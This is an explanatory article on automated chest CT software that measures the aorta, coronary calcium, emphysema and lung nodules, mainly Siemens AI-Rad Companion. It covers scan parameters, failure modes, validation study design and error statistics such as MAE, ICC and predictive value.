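# Automated measurement of the aorta, coronary calcium and emphysema on chest CT: validation, errors and how far clinicians should rely on it

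## What the software measures and how its results reach the clinician

A computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest is a three-dimensional X-ray image of the lungs, heart, large vessels and spine. Doctors usually order one to answer a specific question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a clot in the lung or a tumour that has spread. The same images also show features unrelated to that question. Several companies now sell software that automatically measures the width of the aorta, the calcium in the heart's arteries, the extent of emphysema and the size of any lung nodules. Radiologists call this opportunistic screening because it needs no extra scan or radiation.

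One product that measures all four is AI-Rad Companion Chest CT, from the German company Siemens Healthineers. The company's white paper for customers, *Features, Data, and Algorithms* (2024), describes it as three medical devices sold under one name: one for the lungs, one for the heart and aorta, and one for the spine.

### How a CT scan becomes numbers

In the scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side record how much of the beam gets through. From many thousands of these readings, a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), absorbs X-rays. One slice is normally a grid of 512 by 512 voxels, so a 30 cm length of chest divided into 1 mm slices contains nearly 80 million voxels.

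Each voxel holds a brightness value in Hounsfield units (HU). If $\mu$ is the tissue's X-ray absorption, then

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

which puts air at −1000 and water at 0. Fat lies near −100, healthy lung (mostly air, with some tissue and blood) somewhere around −850, and calcium well above 130. All four measurements start from this grid. The software marks which voxels belong to the organ or lesion, a step known as segmentation, and then counts the marked voxels or measures distances across them.

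The HU values depend on how the radiographer ran the scan as well as on the patient. Slice thickness, for example, affects how a fleck of calcium 1 mm deep is measured if it has a true value of 400 HU and is surrounded by fat at −100 HU. In a 1 mm slice, the fleck can fill its voxel, which then measures 400 HU. In a 3 mm slice, the voxel averages one part calcium with two parts fat and measures about 67 HU. The Siemens software only considers voxels of at least 130 HU as possible calcium, so it would miss the fleck in the thicker slice.

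Thin slices have more noise, or random speckle in the HU values, because fewer X-ray photons contribute to each voxel. A lower radiation dose reduces the photon count further. Noise grows roughly with the inverse square root of that count, so a scan at a quarter of the dose is about twice as noisy. This matters for lung cancer screening, where radiographers deliberately keep the dose low.

The reconstruction kernel is the filter that turns raw detector data into images. A hard kernel gives sharper edges but more noise, and radiologists like it for fine lung detail. A soft kernel gives smoother images, which suit the heart and vessels. The kernel is applied after the scan, so a hospital can make both versions from one scan and can get two different emphysema figures for the same lung. Siemens Healthineers recommends thin slices with a soft to medium kernel as the best compromise across its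 measurements.

Contrast agent is an iodine solution that the radiographer injects into a vein to make blood appear bright on the scan. It makes the inside of the aorta easy to distinguish from its surroundings, but it also puts blood in the same brightness range as calcium. The Siemens software therefore measures coronary calcium only on scans without contrast, while it measures the aorta with or without it.

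The last setting is ECG gating, which times the scan to the heartbeat so that the images come from a moment when the heart is nearly still. Dedicated heart scans use gating, but most ordinary chest scans do not, so the heart and the first few centimetres of the aorta can appear blurred or doubled. Opportunistic measurement has to use these ordinary scans because they are the ones hospitals already have.

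### Why these four findings matter, and why reports leave them out

The aorta is the main artery leaving the heart. When its wall weakens, it widens, usually without symptoms, and a wide aorta is more likely to tear or burst. Surgeons can replace the weak segment, with far better results in a planned operation than in an emergency. Siemens Healthineers takes this argument for checking the aorta on every chest scan from the 2010 American guidelines on thoracic aortic disease. The same guidelines recommend measuring the aorta at nine fixed places, partly so that doctors don't mistake a change in where or how it was measured for growth.

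Calcium in the coronary arteries is a sign of atherosclerosis, the fatty disease of artery walls that leads to heart attacks. More calcium generally means more disease, and a doctor who knows about it can discuss statins, blood pressure and smoking with the patient years before symptoms appear. Cardiologists usually grade it with the Agatston score, which weights the area of each deposit by its peak brightness and is meant to be measured on a gated scan. For ordinary chest CT, professional bodies accept a simpler assessment. American guidelines from 2016 call for doctors to evaluate and report coronary calcium on every chest CT without contrast, and a British consensus statement recommends grading it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The Siemens software reports the calcium volume in cubic millimetres instead of an Agatston score.

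Emphysema is the destruction of the thin walls between the lung's air sacs, most often by smoking. This leaves larger pockets of air, which look abnormally dark on CT. Emphysema is one component of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and breathing tests often miss its early stages. Software usually measures it as LAV%, the percentage of lung volume darker than −950 HU. A radiologist judging by eye would write "mild" or "moderate", which is harder to compare from one year to the next.

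Lung nodules are small rounded spots in the lung. Most are harmless scars or old infections, but a few are early cancers that surgery can still cure. The next step depends mainly on the nodule's size and growth. Guidelines from the Fleischner Society, an international body of chest radiologists, tie follow-up to a nodule's diameter or, better, its volume. According to Siemens Healthineers' product page, *AI-Rad Companion Chest CT*, the software calculates the volume of every nodule it finds and its largest diameter in two and in three dimensions, and adds up the total.

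Radiologists are good at reporting nodules but much less consistent at reporting emphysema, coronary calcium and a dilated aorta. In a study of 100 consecutive chest scans by Yacoub and colleagues, which the white paper cites, the original reports mentioned nodules in 81 of the 83 patients who had them, emphysema in 23 of 31, coronary calcium in about three quarters and a dilated aorta in only 7 of 27. Rückel and colleagues, whom the company also cites, ran the software on 105 whole-body emergency scans and had radiologists confirm what it found. The original reports had left out a widened aorta in 34 patients, coronary calcium in 17 and a nodule that called for action in 2.

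Time probably explains much of this. Readers can see a nodule as they scroll, but to measure an aorta properly they have to tilt the image until the slice is perpendicular to the vessel, and repeat this at each position. Before a clinic in Linz, Austria, adopted the software, its radiographers spent 15 to 20 minutes per examination preparing these views by hand. In an emergency department, the reader is also looking for bleeding and fractures, which are more urgent than a slightly wide aorta.

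Siemens has an interest in the gap looking large, and radiologists may have left out some of these findings deliberately. A radiologist can see a mildly dilated aorta in an 85-year-old with a broken hip and reasonably choose not to mention it. The counts therefore overstate how many findings radiologists failed to see, but they are a fair guide to how many will be missing from the report when the next doctor reads it.

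### From scanner to report

Suppose a 66-year-old smoker has a chest CT without contrast for a persistent cough. Once the scanner has reconstructed the images, it sends them to the hospital's picture archive (PACS), where the radiologist will read them. At the same time, it sends a copy to AI-Rad Companion, and the analysis starts automatically.

The software first checks which of its algorithms suit the images. It ignores data that do not meet its requirements, according to the US clearance text for an earlier version of the lung module, republished on the website Innolitics. An empty result therefore means that no measurement took place, not that the finding is normal.

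At first, the software processed images only in the manufacturer's cloud. The version of the heart and aorta module that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in April 2023 can also run on a computer inside the hospital, known as edge deployment (FDA, 2023). The images then stay on site for processing, while the system remains connected to the cloud so that the company can monitor and maintain it.

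The results come back to the PACS or to a separate review page in a web browser. They take several forms:

- A summary table lists every measurement on one page, with colours to mark values outside set limits. It arrives as a picture, so nobody can edit the numbers in it.
- Coloured overlays sit on the slices and show where the software drew its outlines. For nodules and aortic diameters the reader can switch them on and off.
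- 3D renderings show the whole aorta or the position of a nodule at a glance.
- A structured report carries the same findings as coded data that other programs can read. With it a hospital can pass a diameter straight into the radiologist's draft, and the reader can edit or delete single findings.

The overlay is the part to check, because only it shows what the software measured. A table entry of 46 mm looks the same whether the line across the aorta is in the right place or extends into the neighbouring vein. The 2023 version lets users reject one wrong diameter at the aortic root and keep the others, whereas the previous version only let them accept or reject the aortic measurements as a set.

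The colours depend on cut-offs that differ between hospitals and countries. A hospital can set its own ranges for emphysema. For coronary calcium, Siemens supplies default limits in some markets but none in the United States, so two patients with identical calcium volumes can get different colours.

The radiologist can have the software's results open from the start of the reading. The annotated slices then scroll in step with the originals, highlighting draws attention to possible abnormalities, and the measurements are ready to add to the report. Siemens recommends this when the aim is to save effort on repetitive measuring. Alternatively, in what the company calls "spell checker" mode, the radiologist reads the scan in the usual way and glances at the results table just before closing the case.

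A radiologist who has already seen "aorta 46 mm" will find it hard to form an independent opinion of the aorta, and one who follows the highlights may look less carefully at the rest of the scan. Reading the scan before seeing the results avoids this, and the company presents spell-checker mode as the choice for unbiased reading. But this order loses much of the time saving, because the radiologist has already made the measurements or skipped them. It also works only if the radiologist is willing to reopen a finished case when the software's table differs from their own findings.

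The software looks for a fixed list of findings, so Siemens goes too far in saying that a last glance confirms that nothing was missed. The FDA clearance text of March 2024 for the current lung module, in Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion (Pulmonary)*, describes the module as an adjunct that is not designed to detect anything outside its list, and says that a qualified professional should review the original images for all suspected disease. If our smoker's cough came from an enlarged lymph node pressing on an airway, a clean results table would not rule that out.

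### The products on the market

Siemens's AI-Rad Companion is one of several packages that cover multiple organs in one pass. AI-CVD, from the Houston company HeartLung, covers more organs. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 to measure calcium in the coronary arteries, the aortic wall and two heart valves, along with the heart chambers, the fat around the heart, the aorta and pulmonary artery, lung and liver density, bone, muscle and body fat (FDA, 2025). The clearance does not include lung nodules. AI-CVD's indications exclude diagnosis and risk prediction, so it supplies only measurements for a clinician to interpret. Users have less control than with AI-Rad Companion because they can accept or reject each segmentation but cannot correct it. If the outline of an aorta is slightly off, they must either accept a slightly inaccurate measurement or go without one.

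Other companies sell the measurements one at a time. The US firm Imbio has one cleared product for the coronary calcium score and another for lung density. The Korean company Coreline Soft also has separate tools for nodules and coronary calcium in its AVIEW range. Its newest, AVIEW Aorta Metrics, divides the aorta into zones and measures the diameter of each. The FDA cleared it on 16 October 2026, the company's thirteenth such clearance (Hodson, 2026, *Aortic Quantitative Analysis Software Cleared by FDA*).

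The newest tools are two from Qure.ai. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software for Lung Nodule and Coronary Artery*, reported their clearance on 30 November 2026. qCT Lung detects nodules of 4 mm or more, measures their diameter and volume, and describes their texture, any calcification and whether they have the spiky edges that raise suspicion of cancer. qCT CAC gives a total calcium score and a four-tier risk grade from chest or dedicated heart scans. Qure.ai says hospitals can already bill Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, for both tools under existing codes.

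AI-Rad Companion reports a calcium volume, while AI-CVD and qCT CAC report a calcium score, so a buyer cannot compare the two numbers directly. The FDA clears a device after finding it substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so clearance does not show which product is more accurate.

### Who reads the results

Radiologists are the main users, but the companies also intend the software for other physicians. The US indications for the heart and aorta module of AI-Rad Companion include physicians in emergency medicine, urgent care, specialty care and general practice. The lung module had the same list until its March 2024 clearance, when Siemens removed emergency and urgent care physicians. Siemens described the change as a clarification to match the intended users and the risk analysis. An emergency physician in the United States who opens a full set of results may therefore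 be an intended reader of the aortic diameter but not of the emphysema percentage beside it.

Rückel and colleagues suggested that doctors outside radiology might gain more from such software than radiologists do, particularly in hospitals where no radiologist is on duty at night or reports arrive slowly. That seems plausible for the measurement itself, but these doctors would find it harder to check, because they have had much less practice at judging whether an outline on a CT slice follows the wall of the aorta.

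## Checking that the scan is one the software can measure

Checking which images the software received, and whether they suit the measurement, comes before judging its outline of the aortic wall and takes much less practice. Most of this information is in the header, a set of text fields that the scanner stores with every image. It makes sense to check the choice of images first, since a mistake there affects everything else, and then slice thickness, kernel, tube voltage, contrast and coverage.

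### Which images the software received

A chest CT examination is usually archived as several series, different sets of images made from the same raw data. These may include thin slices with a soft kernel, thin slices with a hard kernel for the lungs, thicker slices for quick reading, and views from the front and side. AI-Rad Companion runs all its modules on one series. Siemens Healthineers specifies original cross-sectional slices with no gaps between them and no tilt of the scanner ring, which rules out the front and side views.

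A person or a routing rule has to pick that series. Pradella, Achermann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a deep learning tool to detect missed aortic dilatation*, ran a prototype of the software on nearly 20,000 chest scans from Basel and always sent it the thinnest soft-kernel series, with slices 0.6 to 1.0 mm thick. A hospital that automates the choice will often rely on header text, which can be missing or wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the series description named the direction of view for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest X-rays, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have mislabelled a side view as frontal. CT series descriptions are also free text, though the rates will differ.

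Software can also label the series from the images themselves. One such tool, tested in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, correctly distinguished scans with contrast from scans without it in all 105 chest examinations. However, it left 7 of them without a body-part label, so a rule that forwards only scans labelled "chest" would have skipped those. The reader can also check the series by looking up its description and then comparing the annotated slices with the originals. A hard-kernel series looks grainier than a soft one.

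### The published limits and the reasons for them

AI-Rad Companion accepts slices up to 3 mm thick. Thicker slices blend small structures with their surroundings, as with the 1 mm fleck of calcium described earlier. For nodule detection, the software passes the images to a separate Siemens program, syngo.CT Lung CAD. According to the US clearance text in Innolitics' *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)* (2023), that program accepts slices up to 2.5 mm and works best at 1.25 mm. A 3 mm series can therefore meet AI-Rad Companion's general limit but exceed the nodule detector's.

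Other products set different limits on slice thickness. Innolitics' *ClearRead CT CAC* gives a limit of 3 mm for that calcium tool, while another calcium product listed by Innolitics accepts slices up to 5 mm. Results from thick slices may still be less accurate than those from thin ones, even when the software accepts both. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two commercial nodule tools on 5 mm slices from 102 patients. The tools found 80% to 89% of the nodules and masses, compared with 90% to 94% for the two radiologists, and made 5 to 8 false marks per scan, compared with 2 to 4. The study didn't test thin slices, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the thickness.

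Siemens prefers a soft to medium kernel because the calcium and emphysema measurements count voxels beyond a fixed HU value, which makes them sensitive to noise. The nodule detector works with a wider range of kernels, since Siemens validated it on smooth, medium and sharp ones.

The reconstruction method matters as well as the kernel. Filtered back projection calculates the image directly from the detector readings, while iterative reconstruction refines it in repeated steps to reduce noise. The validation of AI-Rad Companion is narrower than Siemens's description of it as vendor-neutral suggests. For the 2023 heart and aorta module, the FDA summary lists filtered back projection from four manufacturers, and iterative reconstruction only for calcium on Siemens scanners. For the 2024 lung module, the text on Innolitics lists both methods for Siemens, but only filtered back projection for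 GE and Philips. Neither list includes iterative reconstruction on a GE scanner. The software may work well on such scans, but a hospital that uses them would have to test it.

Tube voltage, given as kVp, sets the energy of the X-ray beam. Measuring calcium volume or heart volume requires a scan taken at 100 kVp or more. At lower voltages calcium absorbs relatively more of the beam, so the same deposit looks brighter, more of its voxels pass the 130 HU threshold and its measured volume is too large. The effect is gradual, so even at 100 kVp calcium looks somewhat brighter than at 120 kVp. Radiographers often choose low voltages for slim patients and for contrast scans.

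Heart volume and calcium volume both need a scan without contrast. Iodine brightens the blood, so the search for calcium would begin with whole heart chambers as candidates. The nodule and aorta modules accept scans with or without contrast, and about half of Siemens's test scans for nodule measurement had contrast. A reader who doubts the header can look at the heart. If contrast was used, the blood in at least some of the chambers is much brighter than the muscle around it.

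Incomplete coverage is easy to overlook because a short scan can still produce a table that looks complete. The nodule detector needs images of the whole lung, preferably taken in a single breath-hold. LAV% is a share of whatever lung is in the images, so it can be too low if the scan cuts off the top of the lungs, where smokers' emphysema is usually worst. The last of the nine aortic measuring sites is at the coeliac trunk, a branch just below the diaphragm, and some chest scans stop above it. The software also searches for the widest point of the descending aorta all the way to the last slice, so two scans of the same patient that end at different levels can give different maximum diameters even if the aorta has not grown.

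### Why one series cannot suit every measurement

Measuring nodules and vertebrae requires thin slices. A 5 mm nodule spans about five 1 mm slices but only two 3 mm slices, too few to outline its shape well. Thick slices also make vertebral heights hard to measure well, and Siemens sets a stricter limit of 2 mm for the spine, preferably 1 mm or less.

A 1 mm slice has about 1.7 times the noise of a 3 mm slice at the same dose, and noise pushes voxels across fixed thresholds. Suppose a heart fills 1.4 million voxels and its blood and muscle average 40 HU. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 HU, the calcium threshold of 130 HU is three standard deviations above the average, and about 1,900 voxels will cross it by chance. If the noise is 45 HU, the threshold is only two standard deviations above the average, and about 32,000 voxels will cross it. The software then has to separate these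 voxels from real calcium.

The cardiac module rejects a case when it finds too many candidates. Siemens describes no similar rejection step for the emphysema analysis, and noise that lowers healthy lung below −950 HU increases LAV%.

This is why Siemens compromises with thin slices and a softer kernel. A hospital could instead send two series from each examination, but it would have to decide beforehand which measurements to keep from each series.

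### Rejected, partial or wrong without warning

An unsuitable scan can lead to a rejection, a partial report or a wrong number that looks like any other.

Rejections are common enough to plan for. In the Basel study, the prototype failed to process about 7% of the scans. The rate can depend heavily on the type of examination. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, after a hospital introduced a commercial tool for finding lung clots, the tool analysed 90% of ordinary chest CT scans but only 38% of coronary angiograms. A rejection takes up time, but the reader can see that there is no result and measure by hand.

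A partial report leaves out some measurements. In *Assessing the role of an artificial intelligence assessment tool* (Graby, Harris and colleagues, 2023), the software produced a full report for 89% of scans and at least a partial one for 97%. A blank can be misread. For example, if the coronary calcium field is empty because the patient had contrast, someone may later copy it into a letter as "no coronary calcium".

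The wrong number is the dangerous outcome because nothing prompts anyone to check it. It can go into the report, trigger a referral or become the baseline for the next scan. Pradella and colleagues looked at 1,004 scans on which the prototype had measured a dilated aorta although the original report called it normal. The dilatation was false in 552 of them. The radiologist could easily spot these errors in the images of the outlines, but not in the table of diameters.

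Errors that make an abnormal scan look normal are harder to count. The Basel team did not systematically review the more than 17,000 scans that the prototype classed as normal, so their figure of 97% correct holds only if all of those were classed correctly. Radiologists are also less likely to notice a falsely low diameter than a falsely high one, particularly when it agrees with what they already thought.

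Software can detect some of its own failures. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), five versions of a segmentation model outlined the same structures on CT and MRI scans, and disagreement between them was used to flag possible errors. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% to 81% of the poor outlines. But when all five versions missed a structure completely, there were no outlines to compare, so the method could not flag it. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often monitor radiology AI through informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. These all depend on someone noticing a problem, so hospitals cannot count on finding the remaining failures later.

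### How radiation dose affects each measurement

Radiation dose is a good test of these failures because researchers can vary it while the patient stays the same. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, did this with 50 chest scans without contrast. Each scan came with a matching version at 10% of the dose. Subtracting one from the other left an image of the added noise, which the team scaled and put back to imitate other doses. For a target dose $D$, as a fraction of the full dose, the scaling factor is

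$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1/D - 1}{1/0.10 - 1}}$$

$a$ is 0.58 at a quarter of the dose, roughly that of lung cancer screening, and 1.9 at 3% of the dose, roughly that of a chest X-ray.

The team then measured six features at each dose, using the programs TotalSegmentator to outline the organs and AI-CAC to score coronary calcium. Accuracy here means the share of patients who stayed on the same side of a cut-off as at full dose. A patient misclassified at both doses would count as correct, so the study tests whether results stay stable across doses, not whether the diagnosis was right.

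| Feature | Cut-off | Accuracy at reduced dose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | More than 10% of lung below −950 HU | 58% at screening dose | Shifted HU values |
| Coronary calcium | Score above 10 | 96% at screening dose | No output below 5% of full dose |
| Bone density | Vertebra below 100 HU | 98% at screening dose, then a sharp fall | Failed segmentation |
| Muscle quality | Below 30 HU | 84% at chest X-ray dose | Mostly shifted HU values |
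| Liver fat | Below 40 HU | 88% at chest X-ray dose | Mostly shifted HU values |
| Heart size | Above 700 ml | 94% at chest X-ray dose | Little: segmentation held up |

The emphysema measurement degraded first, by a wide margin. At screening dose, 21 of the 50 patients changed category, nearly all from "no emphysema" to "emphysema". The software had outlined the lungs correctly, so an overlay of the lung borders would not have revealed the problem. Calcium scoring failed more safely at very low doses, because AI-CAC gave no score.

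When Li and colleagues corrected for the average shift in HU at each dose, accuracy for emphysema rose to 92%. They derived the correction from the same 50 patients, so accuracy would probably be lower in new patients. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 72% for the uncorrected accuracy.

The team also scanned 22 people twice on a newer photon-counting scanner, once at screening dose and once at about a tenth of that dose. The emphysema measurements agreed well, but the calcium scores agreed less closely. This is encouraging for newer scanners, but both scans were low-dose, so the comparison did not test the change from full dose to screening dose, where the emphysema measurements had gone wrong. The study did not cover the aorta or nodules, and it did not test Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, so its percentages are not error rates for that software. However,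 AI-Rad Companion uses the same −950 HU threshold and is open to the same problem.

### A worked check

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a CT scan for a suspected clot in the lung. The results table shows an ascending aorta of 43 mm, one 7 mm nodule and an LAV% of 14. The calcium field is empty.

According to the header, the series has 1 mm slices, a hard lung kernel and a tube voltage of 100 kVp. The slice thickness is fine for every module and the voltage is just high enough, but the kernel is outside Siemens's recommendation. The blood in the heart is bright, so the patient had contrast. The images run from the top of the lungs to just below their bases and end above the coeliac trunk.

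The reader can use the nodule result after checking the outline, because Siemens validated detection on sharp kernels and tested the measurement on scans with contrast. The 43 mm diameter is provisionally usable. Contrast helps, since 36% of the prototype's dilatation alarms in Basel were false on scans timed for the lung arteries, like this one, compared with 63% on scans without contrast. But the Basel scans were all soft-kernel series, so the reader should inspect the aortic outline and, if the diameter would change the patient's care, repeat the measurement on the soft-kernel series. The missing ninth diameter does not affect the others.

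The reader should ignore the LAV%. The hard kernel tends to raise it, while contrast tends to lower it by brightening the small vessels in the lung, and the reader can't tell from the 14% how large each effect is. The empty calcium field means "not measured", and any calcium or heart volume reported would be unusable because of the contrast.

Sending the soft-kernel series from the same examination would improve the aortic measurement and remove much of the noise from the LAV%, though contrast would still affect the LAV%. Measuring calcium volume would require a scan without contrast, but the radiologist can still grade any obvious coronary calcium by eye.

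## How a comparison with expert readers is designed and read

Even on a suitable scan, the software's measurement will differ somewhat from the true value. Researchers cannot measure a living patient's aorta directly, so most validation studies use radiologists' judgement as the reference standard. The results therefore depend partly on who the radiologists were, what they could see, which patients the study included and how the researchers treated scans the software could not process.

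### Whose measurement counts as correct

Radiologists measuring the same aorta disagree by a few millimetres. For its 2023 clearance, Siemens had readers measure the widest points of the ascending and descending aorta, and 95% of the differences between readers fell within ±3.51 mm, according to the FDA summary. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm for the difference between two readers, or about 1.3 mm for each reader's error. A study that compares the software with a single reader includes that reader's error in its estimate of the software's error.

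Averaging several readers' measurements reduces the problem. Rao, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Comp2Comp*, tested a free program for measuring the abdominal aorta against the average of three board-certified radiologists, who measured without seeing each other's results. If their errors are independent and as large as those of the Siemens readers, the average has an error of about 0.7 mm. Averaging does not remove errors from habits that all three share, such as including the vessel wall in the diameter. An employee of Bunkerhill Health, the company that took the program through FDA clearance, also checked every measurement against written instructions, and the radiologist could change the measurement or reject the employee's comment. This kept the measuring method uniform, but it gave an interested party some influence over the reference standard.

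Other teams ask two readers to agree on one answer. Ridley (2021), in *AI algorithm could aid radiologists in evaluating chest CT exams*, reports that Yacoub and colleagues did this in their study of 100 chest scans, with two radiologists who had eight and ten years of cardiothoracic experience. A consensus can hide how often the readers initially disagreed, and the more confident reader may have decided the doubtful cases.

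Whether the experts saw the software's output matters even more. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence AI-Rad Companion Chest CT vs Experts* (Marques dos Santos, Senra and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of two thoracic radiologists at a Portuguese hospital. The panel gave its own opinion of the scan for emphysema and the spine, but for the aorta it judged whether the software's outline was correct. Checking the outline this way catches one that runs into a neighbouring vein, but it can miss errors of a few millimetres. If the software draws a 41 mm line across an aorta that the panel would have measured at 38 mm without seeing the line, the panel may well accept it as reasonable, and the patient then counts as a correct detection at a cut-off of 40 mm.

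*Reduction of missed thoracic findings in emergency whole-body computed tomography* (Rueckel, Sperl and colleagues, 2021) used the emergency scans from Munich that Siemens cites as evidence of unreported findings. The main reviewer was one radiology resident with three years of experience in thoracic imaging. The resident reviewed what the software had flagged and took ambiguous cases to a board-certified radiologist.

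Some measurements can be checked against a reference that does not depend on anyone's reading of the CT. Rao and colleagues compared their bone density program with DXA, the standard X-ray test for osteoporosis, done within six months of the CT. Such a test is rarely available for the aorta, coronary calcium or nodules, and it would have errors of its own.

### Which patients the study includes, and what happens to failures

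A study of consecutive patients shows roughly what a hospital can expect, because it takes patients as they arrive. Rueckel and colleagues studied 105 consecutive emergency patients and excluded nobody, although heart motion had blurred the images in about 90% of the scans. *The role of AI assistance in the evaluation of unenhanced chest CT* (2026), a similar study from Bolzano in Italy, also began with 105 consecutive emergency patients, but excluded nine who were under 18 and six whose scans had severe motion or metal artefacts. A hospital that runs the software on every scan will still have patients like those six.

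Other studies deliberately include more disease than a hospital would normally see, because a random sample of the same size might contain too few wide aortas to test. Half of the 193 patients in Siemens's aorta test for the 2023 clearance had a dilated aorta, and Rao and colleagues made sure that at least 30% of their patients had an aneurysm. But including more disease also makes the share of correct alarms higher than in everyday use.

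A study can easily leave failed scans out of its results. Suppose a team tests the software on 100 patients, 30 of whom have a dilated aorta. The software fails on 10 scans, 8 of them of dilated aortas, because twisted or previously operated vessels are harder to outline. In the other 90 patients, it detects 20 of the 22 dilated aortas and correctly classifies 62 of the 68 normal ones.

| | Failures left out | Failures counted as errors |
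|---|---|---|
| Dilated aortas found | 20 of 22 (91%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Normal aortas cleared | 62 of 68 (91%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |
| All correct results | 82 of 90 (91%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The paper could accurately report 91% on every line, yet a third of the patients with dilated aortas would not be flagged. Counting every failure as an error is a little harsh, since a reader can see that the measurement is missing and measure by hand. A good paper gives the number of failures and reports results both with failures excluded and with them counted as errors.

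Something similar seems to have happened on a smaller scale in Yacoub's study. In the original reports, radiologists identified 75.4% of the patients with coronary calcium and correctly classed 94.9% of those without it as negative, which fits 46 of 61 and 37 of 39. The software's figure of 89.8% fits 53 of 59, and Siemens Healthineers also gives 59 as the number of positive cases. Two patients with calcium were apparently left out of the software's total but kept in the radiologists'. Counting them as missed would lower the software's figure to 87%, still above the radiologists' 75.4%.

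A study must also decide whether to count measurements that the software produces from a bad outline. In a 2025 calcium study from Bath, 20% of the software's reports failed a quality review, so the accuracy depends heavily on whether those reports are counted. In *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers*, a reader graded every outline as accurate, suboptimal or inaccurate. Such grades are useful if the paper also gives results for all scans together, because a busy clinic may not have anyone to do the grading.

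### How large the errors are

For a diameter or a volume, the basic quantity is the difference $d$ between the software and the reference in each patient. Three common summaries use it:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum d_i \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |d_i| \qquad \text{limits of agreement} = \text{bias} \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Bias is the average error with its sign, so it shows whether the software tends to measure too high or too low. If the software measures 4 mm too much in half the patients and 4 mm too little in the other half, the bias is zero. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign, so in this example it is 4 mm. The limits of agreement are the range expected to contain 95% of the differences, so they are the most useful of the three for judging a single patient's measurement.

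A mean absolute error (MAE) can hide rare but large errors. Siemens reported an MAE of 1.6 mm for the aorta in 2019. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is 2 mm and the 95% limits of agreement are about ±4 mm. But a program that is 1 mm off in 95 patients and 13 mm off in the other five also has an MAE of 1.6 mm. A reader should allow for a few millimetres of error in every result from the first program, but mainly needs to catch the five bad outlines from the second, because its other results are excellent. A reader can distinguish the two patterns with a Bland–Altman plot, which shows every difference against the size of the vessel.

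The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) answers another question: how much of the variation in the measurements comes from real differences between patients. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. If patients' diameters vary with a standard deviation of 6 mm and the error has one of 2 mm, the ICC is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.90. Papers often call agreement at about that level excellent, yet single errors still reach about 4 mm. An aorta of 43 mm could come back as 39 or 47 mm, which may be the difference between no follow-up and a referral. Among patients whose aortas are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, the same software with the same errors would have an ICC of only 0.69.

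In Rao and colleagues' test, their program had an MAE of 1.21 mm in patients without an aneurysm and 2.22 mm in patients with one. Yet the ICC was higher in patients with an aneurysm (0.963) than in those without (0.836), because aneurysms vary so much in size. Anyone who compared only the ICCs would conclude that the program measures aneurysms better.

A high ICC can coexist with a sizeable bias. *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* reported an ICC of 0.904 for calcium volume between an early prototype of AI-Rad Companion and an expert, although the two differed by about 66 mm³ on average. That difference is small for a patient with 2,000 mm³ of calcium but large for one with 50 mm³.

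Correlation is weaker evidence still, especially after the researchers have taken logarithms. They do this because calcium volumes range from almost nothing to several thousand cubic millimetres, and a few very high values would otherwise dominate. But suppose the software doubles every volume $x$. Then

$$\log(2x) = \log 2 + \log x$$

so every value moves up by the same amount and the correlation stays exactly as high as before. Under the default cut-offs that Siemens supplies outside the United States, 100 and 500 mm³, a patient with 60 mm³ and another with 300 mm³ would both move up a category. Zero has no logarithm either, so a team must leave out patients without calcium or add a small constant to every value. Patients with no calcium are the ones in whom a false deposit matters most.

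None of these comparisons tests whether the software gives the same measurement twice. In *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, aortic diameters differed by 0.7 to 1.5 mm on average between two scans taken a few months apart. Such small differences don't show that the measurements are accurate, because the software could make the same error on both scans.

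### How often an alarm is right

For a yes-or-no result, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. A clinician looking at a flagged scan needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The PPV depends on how common the disease is.

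In Yacoub's study, 31 of the 100 patients had emphysema by consensus. The software had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 66.7%, so it correctly flagged 25 patients and wrongly flagged 23 of the other 69. Its positive predictive value was 52%, since 25 of the 48 patients it flagged had emphysema.

In a clinic where one patient in ten has emphysema, 1,000 scans would include 100 patients with the disease and 900 without. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag 81 of the patients with emphysema and 300 of those without, so the PPV would be 21% and about four out of five flagged patients would not have the disease. The original radiology reports, with a lower sensitivity but a specificity of 97.1%, would have a PPV of about 74% in the same clinic. A negative result from the software would still be useful, since about 97% of the patients it did not flag would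 be free of emphysema. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic, which may not be true if, for example, most of its cases are milder and harder to detect.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two readers agree after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had given the same number of positive results at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

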